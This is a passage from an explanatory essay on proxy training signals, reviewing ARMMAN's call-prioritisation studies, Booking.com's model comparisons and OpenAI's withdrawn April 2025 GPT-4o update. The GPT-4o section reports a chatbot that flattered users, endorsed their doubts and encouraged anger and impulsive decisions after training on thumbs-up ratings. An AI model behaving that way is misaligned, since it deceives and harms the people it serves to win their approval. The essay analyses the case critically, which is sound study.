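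Early calls probably worked better because each model selected its most promising candidates first. By the end, health workers had phoned 60% of each group, and the choice of whom to call matters less when most people get a call. A trial with fewer calls might therefore distinguish the two models better. The re-analysis also used 25 weeks of follow-up on the mothers and found signs of a lasting effect.

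### From listening to health

The programme is meant to improve the health of mothers and babies, and engagement is a proxy for that. Training a model on engagement could favour calls that persuade mothers to leave a message playing without learning anything from it.

In the first follow-up, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024), Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues used the decision-focused model to choose about 12,000 mothers to call. Among those who later answered a survey, calls increased listening by 7.4 seconds per message, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 11 seconds. The improvement in health knowledge and behaviour was less certain. The p-value for the overall survey score was 0.13, even when the comparison included only called mothers whose listening had improved relative to others. This restriction favours the calls because the researchers did not apply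 it to the matched mothers who weren't called. Across all matched pairs, the difference in survey scores was smaller.

A second study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), followed 34,453 mothers in three cohorts. It matched mothers who were called with similar mothers in the control group whom the model would have called. It highlights improvements on three of its 23 survey questions in the first two cohorts.

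| Survey question | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| "Correct" answer on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The researchers describe all three results as statistically significant, but the result for iron misses the usual 5% threshold. With 23 questions, about one would fall below that threshold by chance even if the calls had no effect. A standard correction for testing that many questions lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and none of the three results meets it. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to its higher level of listening, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

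The researchers also use the question about birth weight to test whether mothers know their baby's weight, but they count only answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more as correct. A mother who accurately reports a lighter baby gets no credit. When asked simply whether they knew the weight, 99% of both groups said yes, so the higher score may reflect heavier babies rather than better knowledge.

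The groups may also have differed in how likely their members were to answer the phone. The called group included only mothers who had picked up the health worker's call, about 77% of those chosen. The control group never got such a call, so it couldn't be filtered the same way. Both groups had to answer the survey call, which reduces the imbalance but may not remove it.

Even a real improvement in health behaviour would not show that engagement is a good training signal. Health workers can give advice during a call, so a mother may start taking calcium because of the conversation rather than because she listened to more messages. Both follow-ups also compared the decision-focused model only with making no calls, so they can help show whether the programme works, but not whether decision-focused training makes mothers healthier than two-stage training would.

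### Booking.com's deployed models

The ARMMAN trial compared only one pair of models, whereas the travel company Booking.com compared 23 pairs, although its account is now old. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes these comparisons, each between a new model and one already in use. For each pair, it plots the gain in an offline measure of accuracy against the gain in a business metric from a randomised trial with real customers.

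The correlation was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27. Within this group of models, larger accuracy gains did not predict larger business gains. The interval rules out a strong positive relationship in the measured gains but not a weak one. Noise in the trials would also make any real relationship look weaker. If half the variation in measured business gains were noise, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.25, which is inside the interval.

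The sample is also selective, because every new model was compared with one that had already proved useful, and the easy gains may have been gone. A first model that distinguishes business travellers from families might help a great deal, even if a slightly more accurate successor changes few recommendations. The result therefore shows only that accuracy was a poor guide to improving models that were already useful.

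Bernardi and colleagues suggest several explanations, including overoptimisation of a proxy. They describe a recommender that learned to suggest hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare, but the extra choices made them less likely to book. Clicks are closer to the business's goal than a stored label about hotels would be, yet the model still increased clicks without producing bookings.

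### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A chatbot's users can score the whole system directly by rating its answers. OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, for an update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

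The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and the small share of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive measurements than to the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

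OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when other measurements look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users opt in to trying new versions early.

The update that trained the chatbot on thumbs-up ratings also changed how it used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data, among other things. The case therefore cannot establish that training on the ratings made the chatbot sycophantic, although it is often told that way. Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

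| Training signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 65% main reward, 35% ratings | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| The same, with more personal flattery rated 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.805 |

Adding the ratings leaves the honest answer slightly ahead. If memory also makes flattery more personal and raises its rating from 0.9 to 1.0, the flattering answer scores higher. Without the ratings, the change in memory would not have affected the reward. In this example, the problem appears only when both changes are made, so a developer who tested each separately would have missed it.

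To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the three changes and measure sycophancy in each. Its account includes no such comparison. The case does show that a model can pass offline tests and please users in a trial but still have a fault serious enough for its developer to withdraw the model.

### Measuring something outside the training signal

The three cases differ in whether anyone measured an outcome that was not in the training signal. Booking.com's recommender could learn from clicks, but the company routinely measured bookings in randomised trials, so a model that produced only clicks would fail.

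OpenAI's trial with users measured something close to one of the rewards it had just added. If people rate flattering answers more highly, they will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial, so this kind of trial is badly suited to detecting flattery, though it can detect many other faults. The expert testers came closest to evaluating the model independently, but OpenAI went ahead despite their doubts.

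The ARMMAN trial falls between these cases. It measured engagement, the quantity that decision-focused training tries to raise, but used the real behaviour of new mothers instead of an estimate from old records. It could therefore reveal errors in that estimate, but not whether more listening led to better health. The later surveys addressed that question but had no two-stage group, and adding one would require a much larger survey. If the two models' effects on calcium use differed by 3 percentage points, about half the difference reported between calls and no calls, researchers would need roughly 3,400 completed interviews per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The 2025 study had 701 interviews from called mothers and 850 from the control group.
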